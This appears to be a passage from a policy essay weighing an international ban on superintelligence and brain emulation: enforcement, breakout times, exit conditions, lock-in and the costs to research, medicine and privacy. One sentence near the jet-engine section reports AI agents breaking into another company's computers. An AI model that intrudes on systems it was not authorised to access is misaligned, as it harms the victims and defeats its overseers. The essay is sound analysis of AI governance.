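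Governments could also pay people to stay away from forbidden work. In 1994 the United States, Russia and others set up a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful research jobs, so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent. Paying 5,000 AI researchers a million dollars a year each would cost $5 billion a year, much less than the value of the chips the treaty would control. The payments would also give inspectors an easy way to keep in touch with the researchers.

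### Punishing countries

Courts can do little when a government itself breaks the rules. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a member country that suspected another of a violation would first ask it for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council then found a violation, it could impose closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

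Members could also restrict trade, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed, or if there was no time for them, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to limit harm to civilians, seize no territory, and publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

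Scher and colleagues prefer to spell this out because a threat deters better when everyone understands it. The attacker would not need the council's permission, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. Because the council can act only unanimously, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Smaller countries might reasonably see this as a licence for two powers to bomb them. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would doubt that training an AI counts as one, and countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to a broader reading.

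A more practical weakness of sanctions is that they are slow. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran accepted detailed limits in 2015. A government that expelled inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the Strict Threshold, in about twelve days. Nobody knows whether such a model would be dangerous, but the government could finish training it before other countries agreed on sanctions.

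A faster response would be to disable the chips remotely. The draft allows the technical body to require chips with this feature, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a version secure against a capable government would take two to five years. Governments would also be wary of relying on chips that others could switch off, especially for banks and hospitals. Until such chips exist, inspectors could limit how quickly data moves between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because it would hamper large training runs while letting people use existing models, and it needs only small changes to current equipment. A government that had expelled the inspectors could remove the limits, but doing so would take some time.

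The threat of attack is most credible against a small country without nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war. Each could more credibly threaten to resume its own research, which would deter a rival that feared superintelligence or expected to lose the race. But carrying out that threat would end the prohibition.

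## How long could a prohibition last, and who could lift it?

A prohibition can also end without anyone violating it. Technical progress may let people build the banned technology with so few resources that inspectors can no longer find it, or governments may stop wanting the ban. Scher and colleagues think a halt on superintelligence may have to last for decades, but concede that this may not be practical.

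### How better algorithms wear down a limit

The draft treaty's training limits are fixed, but the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so the limits restrict less each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today could be matched in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3) with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level below which nobody needs approval.

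After 4.2 years of better algorithms, a hidden group with 16 H100 chips would also need only about two weeks for a job that now takes about four years. Each chip performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft uses as its standard. At half that speed, the 16 chips together perform 7.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so they need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. The two years and one week given earlier assume 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast.

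A patient group would wait for better algorithms before training. If it waited w years, it would finish after w + 4/3<sup>w</sup> years. The fastest plan is to wait 16 months and then train for 11, which takes 27 months instead of the 48 it would take if the group started training immediately.

The amount of computation a dangerous system would need with today's methods matters more, but nobody knows what it is. Each tenfold increase in that amount would add about 2.1 years to how long a prohibition could last.

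| Computation a dangerous system would need today | Years until 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is enough | Years until 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 8.4 | 12.6 |

On these assumptions, a limit on computation alone would work for about a decade. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but in about six years a gaming card with a tenth of an H100's speed could do in a year what takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today.

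This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today, and a research ban cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold. The compute needed would then fall to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 38 years instead of 6.3. No one knows whether a ban could slow progress that much.

They worry more about sudden discoveries than about the steady trend, because a steady trend gives regulators time to react. A different approach to AI might also need far less computation from the start. They think large improvements are possible, since today's models need much more data than a person does to learn the same things. Their draft would let the technical body test the mid-sized models it allows people to train, to find out how much ability a given amount of computation now produces. Those tests would give warning of progress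 that developers share or use openly, but not of a method someone keeps secret.

### Chip factories and brain scanners

Emulation becomes easier as computers and brain scanning get cheaper. Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to hold ever more transistors, has made computing steadily cheaper. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that governments could delay emulation by regulating chip factories. Emulation needs enormous computing power, Gwern reasoned, which requires more advanced chips that only a few very expensive factories can make.

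When Gwern wrote, fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. Twenty manufacturers could make an older generation of chips, but only five could make the newest. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and a 2017 estimate put the next one planned by the Taiwanese company TSMC at $20 billion. The industry is still concentrated. Scher and colleagues say TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that probably only two or three plants can make most AI chips.

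Gwern argues that regulation would slow progress even if it pushed production into many small factories that are harder to control, because small factories would make chips so expensive. Moore's law has held for more than sixty years, but no government has seriously tried to stop it. Gwern also concedes that slower economic growth would lead to deaths, and does not claim to have shown that the policy is worth it.

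Slowing chip development would also affect which technologies arrive first. Gwern expected uploads to depend mainly on hardware and AGI mainly on better algorithms, so slower hardware would make AGI more likely to come first. AI has since turned out to need a lot of hardware too, which weakens this argument, but anyone who wants uploads before AGI still has reason to be wary of the policy.

It is probably too late to prevent the first human emulation by controlling chip factories. On the figures used earlier, a detailed emulation would need 20,000 H100s, and the world has the equivalent of 40 million, though the estimates in Gwern's essay ranged from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP per second. Controlling factories could still limit how many people can run an emulation. If chips gave 30% more speed per dollar each year, it would take about 27 years before the price of 16 H100s bought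 the computing power of 20,000.

When Gwern (2013) posted the essay on the forum Hacker News, a reader objected that it ignored the imaging methods that uploading would also require. The objection has held up well, since scanning now limits the field more than computing does. Since 1986 the cost of mapping a brain has fallen by roughly 12% a year, to about $100 per neuron. At that rate, the cost would reach $1 per neuron in 35 years, or $86 billion for a human connectome, and one cent per neuron in 70 years.

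Those dates could change suddenly. E11 Bio attributed 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome to proofreading. If software took over that work, the price could fall twentyfold, bringing both dates forward by about 23 years. The software might come from ordinary research on image recognition, which no law on emulation would cover. A ban on emulation would therefore erode less predictably than a ban on AGI, though more slowly.

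### Governments that change their minds

In 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that banned anti-personnel landmines. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) traces how Russia's neighbours joined, from Lithuania in 2003 to Finland and then Poland from 2012. Russia, China and the United States stayed out. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Poland was the last of the five to leave, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The five countries had been members for about 13 to 22 years.

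The Mine Ban Treaty has lost more members than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), found that Finland decided to leave for several reasons, including political changes in Finland and the United States, but above all because of a new assessment of how Russia fights. By October 2026, Finland was reportedly moving to make mines again (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*).

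The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty lets members leave with six months' notice unless they are in an armed conflict. Ukraine, which is at war, says it has "suspended" the treaty instead. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this.

About 160 countries remain in the landmine treaty, and it can still achieve much of its purpose without the five that left. A treaty against superintelligence might fail completely if one capable country left. In that respect it resembles the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. That treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, after 31 years, citing Russian violations. One collapse in 31 years is about 3% a year. At that rate, a treaty would have a 47% chance of lasting 25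 years and a 22% chance of lasting 50. A single case is a poor basis for a forecast, but this one is relevant because two rivals gave up something they both wanted.

Scher and colleagues try to make leaving their proposed treaty harder by requiring 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the country would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This is meant to lengthen the breakout time, the time between when a party decides to break a prohibition and when it succeeds in building what was forbidden. Scrapping all AI chips and the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of today's AI.

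They also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. The two powers could also move important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Without such measures, it is hard to imagine either power surrendering its chips after giving notice that it was leaving. A government that expected to have to surrender them might instead leave without notice.

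### The lifespan of constitutions

Constitutions are also attempts to bind later governments. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions that independent countries had adopted since 1789. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82. In their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. Another version of the 2007 paper gives an average lifespan of 17 years.

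In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins reported that a constitution's yearly risk of death peaks at about 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen, then falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. These rates look too low, because if the risk never exceeded 2.7% a year, about 60% of constitutions would survive for 19 years. But if the shape of the curve is right, a promise is most fragile some years after its makers' urgency has faded and before people take it for granted. An AI treaty signed in 2027 might be most at risk around 2042.

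A ban on one technology is much narrower than a constitution, and it could survive a change of constitution. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features of constitutions and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, so a good deal carries over. But a ban may be less likely to carry over than most clauses if the technology it forbids is worth trillions of dollars, because people would have more to gain from lifting it.

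In their account, the main threat to a constitution is a leader who has too much to lose by obeying it, especially during a war or another crisis. The leader can amend the constitution, get a court to reinterpret it, or throw it out. Constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend, because a leader can change one rule without discarding the rest. They also last longer when people think they were adopted legitimately. Chile's constitution of 1980, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, survived the return to democracy, but only with major amendments.

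### Expiry dates, reviews and supermajorities

Thomas Jefferson thought the dead should not govern the living, so he wanted constitutions to expire after nineteen years, a figure he took from life expectancy tables. James Madison saw more merit in constitutions that last, as Elkins and colleagues recount in the introduction to their book.

A sunset clause applies Jefferson's idea to a single law, which lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it. The American ban on assault weapons had a ten-year sunset clause and ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a milder version, which required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

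Frequent renewal is risky even when a rule is popular. If supporters have a 95% chance of winning each vote, a rule has a 36% chance of surviving twenty years of yearly votes, and an 81% chance if the votes are held every five years. A known end date also encourages companies to keep their teams together and prepare for the ban to end, which would preserve practical skills that a long ban might erode. Sunset clauses make sense where an unnecessary ban would do more harm than an accidental lapse, which is true of many rules about research but not of a ban on something that could kill everyone.

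Periodic review keeps a rule in force while people examine it. Scher and colleagues' treaty would have no end date, but all members would meet every three years to assess it, or more often if AI changed quickly. Reviews can become a formality, however. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold one every five years, and the 2015 and 2022 reviews ended without an agreed document. Reviewers of an AI ban should at least have to publish the extent to which better algorithms have weakened the limits, and what harmless work the ban has stopped.

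A supermajority requirement protects a ban from a brief shift in opinion. The draft treaty goes further by letting any member of its Executive Council block a change, which Scher and colleagues count as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules. But the findings on constitutions suggest that governments often abandon rules they cannot amend. A country that failed for years to get an exemption for a medical system might leave the treaty. A better rule would let a simple majority tighten the limits or exempt narrow applications, but require a large majority to loosen the limits on general-purpose systems.

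A permanent ban would do the most to discourage investors and students, because they could not wait for the field to reopen. But legislators can rarely make anything permanent. The British Parliament, for example, cannot bind its successors. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments to some principles, including human dignity, but the German people could still adopt a new constitution. Legislators who passed a permanent ban would also be assuming that no evidence could ever make superintelligence acceptable, which hardly anyone in this debate believes.

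A ban on AGI should probably have no expiry date, a review every year or two, and voting rules that favour caution. A licensing rule for human emulations could safely have a ten-year sunset clause for now, since probably no one will be able to build one before the rule lapses in the late 2030s. Legislators should remove the sunset clause once someone has emulated a mouse.

### What would have to be true before anyone lifted it

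An exit condition is something that must be true before a prohibition may end. The table compares two published sets of exit conditions for superintelligence with a possible set for human emulation.

| | Statement of October 2025 | Draft treaty | Possible set for human emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably | Years of success in alignment research, and agreement that the methods work | Emulated mice and monkeys that learn and behave like the originals for months |
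| Consent | Strong public buy-in | None suggested | Consent of the people scanned, and a vote in parliament |
| Misuse | None stated | Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI | Storage that thieves cannot copy, and enforceable limits on copies and speed |
| Who may build it | Not stated | A globally monitored project | Licensed laboratories |
| Effects on society | None stated | Leaders may add conditions on jobs and concentrated power | Rules on work and voting before the first emulation runs |
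| Treatment of the new minds | None stated | None suggested | A right to be paused instead of deleted, and an independent advocate |

The statement's conditions are simple enough that tens of thousands of people have signed it, but they don't specify who counts as a scientist or how strong public support must be. A consensus looks distant. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything.

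The draft treaty's conditions are more concrete but partly circular, because alignment researchers would have to build a record of success while the treaty stopped them from training the systems that matter most. Their record would come from weaker models, and it might be short. At 95% confidence, ten successes in a row would rule out only a failure rate above 26%. To rule out a rate above 1%, researchers would need about 300 in a row, and even then they would learn little about a new kind of system.

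Governments could reduce this problem by lifting the ban in steps. At each step they might raise the training limit tenfold, but only after researchers had published detailed predictions of how the next models would behave. If the predictions were wrong, the limit would go back down. Going from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take three steps, or nine years if each step took three years. This would test whether researchers understood what they were building, though the last step could still be fatal.

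Researchers could test the safety conditions for emulation more directly, because they could compare each emulated animal with the original. Animal tests would not show whether a human upload would seek power or slowly change its character. A sensible next step would be to emulate one person who had agreed to be scanned for that purpose, with the emulation running no faster than a person and having no internet access.

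### Who would judge

The draft treaty would let the United States and China lift the halt by agreeing to an amendment. The other members could only give advice, even though everyone would bear the risk.

Almost every possible judge has a reason to get the answer wrong:

- AI companies would profit from reopening the field.
- Inspectors would lose their jobs if it reopened, and the public would blame them for a disaster but hardly notice a cure that came ten years late.
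- Alignment researchers might want to continue a halt that pays for their work, or might be too proud of their solution to see its flaws.
- Governments might want to reopen the field because they expect to win the race.

The pool of experts would also change during a long ban. After twenty years, most people who understood frontier AI would have chosen a career in a largely forbidden field. Many of them might be impatient for the ban to end, while people who agreed with it might have studied something else. AI systems could help check the evidence, but they might have their own interests in the outcome.

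Governments may also lift a ban because they fear a secret project elsewhere, even if the research is no safer. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may have to weigh the danger of such a project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A false rumour could thus end the halt before any exit condition had been met. Good inspections would therefore help keep the ban in place even if nobody was cheating.

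Dividing the decision among several judges could reduce the effect of bias. Suppose there are five, each with a 5% chance of wrongly declaring superintelligence safe and an 80% chance of recognising when it is safe.

| Votes needed to lift the ban | Chance of lifting it wrongly | Chance of lifting it when it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | More than 99% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 94% |
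| All five | Almost zero | 33% |

A majority does well on both counts only if the judges make their mistakes independently. Five panels that relied on the same faulty test would be little better than one. The panels should therefore come from different countries and professions and run their own tests. The right to withdraw also undermines the arrangement, because any country able to build superintelligence alone can act as if its own vote were enough to lift the prohibition.

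### Dath ilan

Dath ilan, a fictional parallel Earth imagined by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, goes much further than any treaty. He introduced it in an April Fools' Day post and developed it in later stories. Its Keepers, whose job is to think about dangerous ideas, conclude that some technologies threaten everyone. Their leader secretly tells nine legislators, and together they ask a closed assembly of 324 representatives to slow or stop several technologies, without telling them the full reasons.

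Dath ilan then hides its own history, so that nobody can follow the reasoning that led to the danger. It holds back computer chips and puts its AI research in a single secret site. About a fifth of its most intelligent people appear to retire or burn out, but actually go to work there. Schools teach some of the ideas that AI safety would need, disguised as lessons about other things. Ordinary people never learn that AI is a danger, so hardly anyone is tempted to build it.

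The plan deals with some problems that the draft treaty leaves open. Nobody outside the secret project knows there is anything to race for, so there is no race. The ban also has a clear exit condition, the success of the project. Yudkowsky has reportedly put dath ilan's chance of solving alignment at 97%. But he invented both the policy and the people, who are far better at cooperating than real people are, so the story isn't evidence that the policy would work.

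Secrecy would also leave no independent judge. The Keepers decide what is dangerous, supervise the only people working on it, and would decide when it was safe. One of Yudkowsky's characters notices that corrupt Keepers could steer the civilisation without anyone finding out. Honest Keepers could also be mistaken, and nobody else would know enough to correct them. Real governments could not copy the plan, since billions of people have already heard of AI and many own textbooks on it.

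### Could AGI make a ban permanent?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could preserve an institution for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of their examples is an institution that enforces a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. They claim only that this would be feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

Past governments fell because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies changed people's values, or soldiers or citizens rebelled. AGI systems would not age, and an institution staffed by them would not depend on human soldiers. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together, it would also have no strong foreign enemy.

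The institution would also need to preserve its purpose. People can argue for centuries about the intent behind a written law, but an AGI or a brain emulation could store a detailed understanding of the law and apply it to new cases. Keeping several copies would protect that understanding against damage. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted, a majority will be corrupted about once in 3,400 times with three copies and about once in 100,000 with five.

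The systems' values might still drift as they learned, so for important decisions the institution could restart an original copy, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. It could also brief several copies differently and let them debate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure of this part than of the rest, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They still think a society willing to give up growth and new technology could remain stable on Earth for millions of years.

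The guardian of a ban on AGI would itself be an AGI, so people would have to build one, and know how to align it, before it could enforce anything. By then they would have met the most important exit condition for the original ban. The guardian could still be useful afterwards, for example to stop anyone from building a badly designed superintelligence or torturing emulations, but it would not help humanity through the dangerous period beforehand. If it used brain emulations as judges, it would also have to copy, reset and delete them indefinitely, which is much of what Bradley and Saad object to in Emma's treatment.

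A mistake could also last as long as the institution. Even a sensible limit often contains an arbitrary number, like the 14 days in British embryo law, and it would be absurd for a guardian to enforce that number for a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise this danger and suggest an institution that could be changed only through approved routes, such as a democratic vote or moral reflection. The institution could also become more stable gradually, as people grew surer of what they wanted. For the first century, it might protect only the voting procedure and leave the ban open to repeal.

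## What would prohibition cost in freedom, knowledge and power?

A ban on AGI could work as intended and still do harm. Scientists would lose the freedom to pursue some questions, patients might wait longer for treatments, and governments would gain powers that they could misuse. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead, burdening industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, but they think the race to superintelligence would be worse.

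### Freedom of inquiry

People cannot debate facts that the law forbids anyone to discover. A government that disliked the likely results of research on gun violence could ban the studies instead of censoring the reports. The US First Amendment strongly protects publication, but the Supreme Court has never decided how far it protects experiments. *Science as Speech* (Ram, 2017) argues that judges should ask why a government wants to stop an experiment.

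Under Ram's test, a law is usually valid if it aims to prevent harm from the experiment itself. For example, legislators could ban cloning for research to protect the women who supply the eggs. The South Korean scientist Woo Suk Hwang used more than 2,000 eggs, some obtained unethically, in cloning research whose results he faked. But a law is suspect if it aims to keep people from learning something. Ram therefore thinks a compulsory ban on risky flu research would probably fail in court if the government's reason was that others might misuse the results.

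Ram allows two exceptions. If the government could lawfully stop publication of a result, it could also stop the research. It might also be able to forbid the search for knowledge that has only harmful uses, but little knowledge is purely harmful. In 2011 American biosecurity advisers asked two journals to leave details out of papers on the bird flu viruses that spread between ferrets. The advisers withdrew the request the next year, partly because knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in nature.

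A limit on large training runs should pass Ram's test, since a large run might itself create something dangerous. Article VIII of the draft treaty would be harder to justify under that test, because it would stop people from looking for better algorithms, even on small computers, on the grounds that someone might misuse what they found. A better algorithm could also make medical AI cheaper, so the exception for purely harmful knowledge would not cover it.

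*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, which is notable because Aaron Scher also co-wrote the treaty. It relies partly on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged rules requiring a licence to publish his encryption program. An appeals court treated code that people read as a form of expression, but not code that only machines read. The case set no binding precedent, but Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers discuss with each other, but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

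They expect courts to accept a licensing system for AI models. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the information poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An algorithm that might contribute to superintelligence in five years could hardly count as immediate. Putting the rule in a treaty would not help, because American courts do not let treaties override constitutional rights. The draft's ban on teaching and publishing prohibited research is therefore the part most likely to fail in the United States.

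EFF, the digital-rights group that fought the old controls on encryption, goes further and argues that restricting public access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns. But *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* (2009) argues that elected representatives, rather than judges, should decide questions of general social welfare. That is a good argument for letting legislators set training limits, since everyone would share the danger, but a weaker one for letting them restrict publication, because the forbidden papers might include evidence that the ban is unnecessary.

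European law gives governments more room to restrict research. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but Article 52 allows limits that have a basis in law, serve a public interest and go no further than necessary. The Charter also forbids reproductive cloning. The EU's highest court has enforced these protections, ruling in 2020 that Hungary had violated academic freedom with a law that drove most of the Central European University out of Budapest. A European government defending a ban on AI research would have to explain why licensing would not be enough.

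The main international treaty on social and economic rights requires its members to respect the freedom that research needs, and gives everyone a right to benefit from scientific progress. Members may limit these rights by law to promote the general welfare. In 2020 the UN committee that interprets the treaty endorsed precaution against serious but uncertain harm. A well-drafted ban could probably satisfy these rules. But the rules would do little to restrain the two countries that would run the AI treaty, since the United States never ratified the rights treaty and China has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee.

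### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

In a 2019 paper, Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (helpful inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asked readers to imagine that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Even if almost everyone behaved well, somebody would soon destroy a city.

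Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. Police cannot reliably stop small groups from secretly breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and some people would cause destruction if they could. He therefore thought that surviving a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, might require extremely intensive policing, effective global governance, or both.

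Bostrom illustrated such policing with a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send data to software, which would alert officials to suspicious behaviour. At his illustrative price of $140 per person per year, monitoring 8.3 billion people would cost about $1.2 trillion, or roughly 1% of annual world output. He did not claim that the hypothesis was true or recommend the tag, and he acknowledged that such a system could entrench a tyranny.

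Critics think this danger deserves more weight. The philosopher Émile Torres attacked Bostrom in 2021 for treating global surveillance as a serious option. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government would be unusually hard to escape, because it would have no foreign rivals and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. He guessed there was a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Bostrom's hypothesis is also hard to disprove, since a harmless invention never shows that the next one will be harmless, so a government could use it to justify surveillance forever.

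For now, a ban on AGI would require much less surveillance than Bostrom's tags, because developers need large data centres and scarce skills. But the number of people worth watching could grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and that perhaps tens of millions know the basics of AI. A superintelligence that someone could build on a home computer would be much like Bostrom's household bomb, and inspectors would have reason to watch all of these people. The treaty limits the freedom of a few scientists partly to keep that from becoming possible, which would protect everyone else's privacy.

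Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to centralise computing, monitor training runs and track researchers. Scher also warns that governments could use verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. But Scher and colleagues think that racing to superintelligence creates a greater risk of authoritarianism. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A halt would give the public time to decide who should control it.

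This is a good reply to anyone who prefers an unregulated race. It is less convincing against milder policies, such as licensing AI companies and making them liable for harm, which could also limit the power of the companies' owners. The treaty also would not stop a government from using today's AI to spy on its own citizens.

The American bill could reach ordinary people sooner. According to Reason, it bans developing, deploying, funding or possessing a system with even one precursor characteristic, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Many people have downloaded AI models to their own computers, and the police would sometimes have to search those computers to enforce a ban on possession.

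### Treatments that would come late

AI has already helped biology a great deal. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The company later released more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training the model took 128 processor cores about eleven days. Even at full speed, the cores would have performed about 7.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in that time, so the draft treaty would have allowed the run without approval.

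Newer biological models are larger. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale used about 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train ESM3, which designed a glowing protein very different from any known in nature. A training run of that size would exceed the treaty's Strict Threshold by 7%, so it would need an exemption. Officials could grant one for a model that works only on proteins, but the treaty's restrictions on research might do more damage than its limit on compute. AlphaFold relied on attention, a technique borrowed from machine translation. Scher and colleagues hope that restricting general AI research would do negligible harm outside AI, but over several decades medicine could lose many ideas like this one.

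A ban on emulating human brains would harm patients less, at least for now. In 2024, doctors in California reported implanting electrodes in the brain of a man with a paralysing disease. When he tried to speak, a computer turned the signals into words with about 97% accuracy. The system used recordings from a few hundred electrodes and required no connectome or emulation. Restrictions on brain mapping could do more harm, because nobody knows which diseases a detailed map would help to explain.

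The largest possible loss is the benefit of AI that does not exist yet. About 62 million people die each year. If a 30-year halt prevented AI that would have averted one death in a hundred, about 19 million more people would die over that period, equal to 0.2% of the people now alive. By this count, the halt would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points.

But some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease, and even ageing. If it would have prevented almost every death from the start, about 1.9 billion people, or 22% of the world's population, would die because of a 30-year halt. The halt would save more lives than that only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 22 percentage points. Under that assumption, the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable would not be enough to justify a 30-year halt, but it could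 justify a five-year one, for which the threshold is just under 4 points.

This calculation overstates the benefit of superintelligence, since even a perfect drug takes time to test and distribute. It also leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived, and counting them would strongly favour caution. But it shows why two people who agree about the danger can disagree about a ban, because one may expect much more from the technology. Doctors could keep using existing AI during a halt, and hospitals have probably not yet found all its uses.

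### Who would carry on

Prohibition could leave dangerous research to the people least fit to do it, because cautious scientists tend to obey the law while reckless ones may continue in secret or move abroad. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects that a permanent American ban would guarantee that the country fell behind. He adds that because AI's abilities are hard to measure, authoritarian governments could "play games with the rules". Ram notes that censoring the American bird flu paper would have achieved little when a Dutch team had comparable results.

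Whether displacement makes a ban counterproductive depends on how much research continues and how much more dangerous it becomes. As a rough model, suppose the total danger equals the amount of research multiplied by its danger per unit. If a criminal ban cut frontier AI research to 10% of its former level, the upper end of Scher's estimate, it would increase the total danger only if the remaining research became more than ten times as dangerous per unit.

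A national ban has much less room for error. A ban that removed half of the world's research would increase the total danger if the other half became more than twice as dangerous, and a rushed military project that skipped safety tests could easily be that much worse than today's leading companies. Displacement is a strong argument against a permanent national ban, but a weaker one against a treaty that includes every country able to compete. It is weaker still against a short national pause used to negotiate such a treaty. Marcus himself is open to a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting several years.

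### Jet engines in 1920

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has compared banning research on superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. In a similar argument on the social network X in 2024, he wrote that nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make a long-distance jet airliner safe, because nobody had invented the turbojet. Engineers later made jets very safe through decades of careful improvement. He thought it was just as premature to worry about controlling superintelligence before anyone had a hint of a design for a machine "smarter than a house cat".

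LeCun has long argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, an early ban would do harm and bring few benefits. A limit on training language models would restrict a useful product and leave others free to discover the more dangerous design. Legislators would not know which designs to forbid, and safety researchers would have nothing realistic to test. Legislators might also neglect present problems, which is another of Marcus's complaints about the American bill.

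Jet designers learned some of their safety lessons from fatal accidents. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators traced the accidents to metal fatigue around openings in the cabin, and later designers avoided the mistake. This method works when people survive to investigate the accident, and supporters of a ban fear that nobody would survive the first failure of a superintelligence. LeCun's comparison depends on early failures being small enough to learn from, which is the main point in dispute.

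An early ban could be less intrusive than a late one. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would mean more surveillance. More chips would also be in circulation by then, and countries might have built secret data centres.

LeCun's remark about house cats is less convincing now that AI agents do much of the work at AI companies and a group of them has broken into another company's computers. Reason reports that the evaluation group METR recently found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, but it makes 1920 a poor comparison for AI. The comparison still suits human brain emulation, because nobody has the data to attempt it.

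### How prohibitions spread

An agency set up to enforce a ban can usually find more things to ban. The US Federal Bureau of Narcotics opened in 1930, when federal drug law mainly covered opiates and cocaine. Its head, Harry Anslinger, then campaigned for the 1937 law that in effect banned cannabis. In 1970 Congress placed cannabis, LSD and psilocybin in the most restricted class of drugs. Scientists could still study them with permission, but it was hard to get. Until 2021, American scientists could legally obtain cannabis for research from only one farm, at the University of Mississippi.

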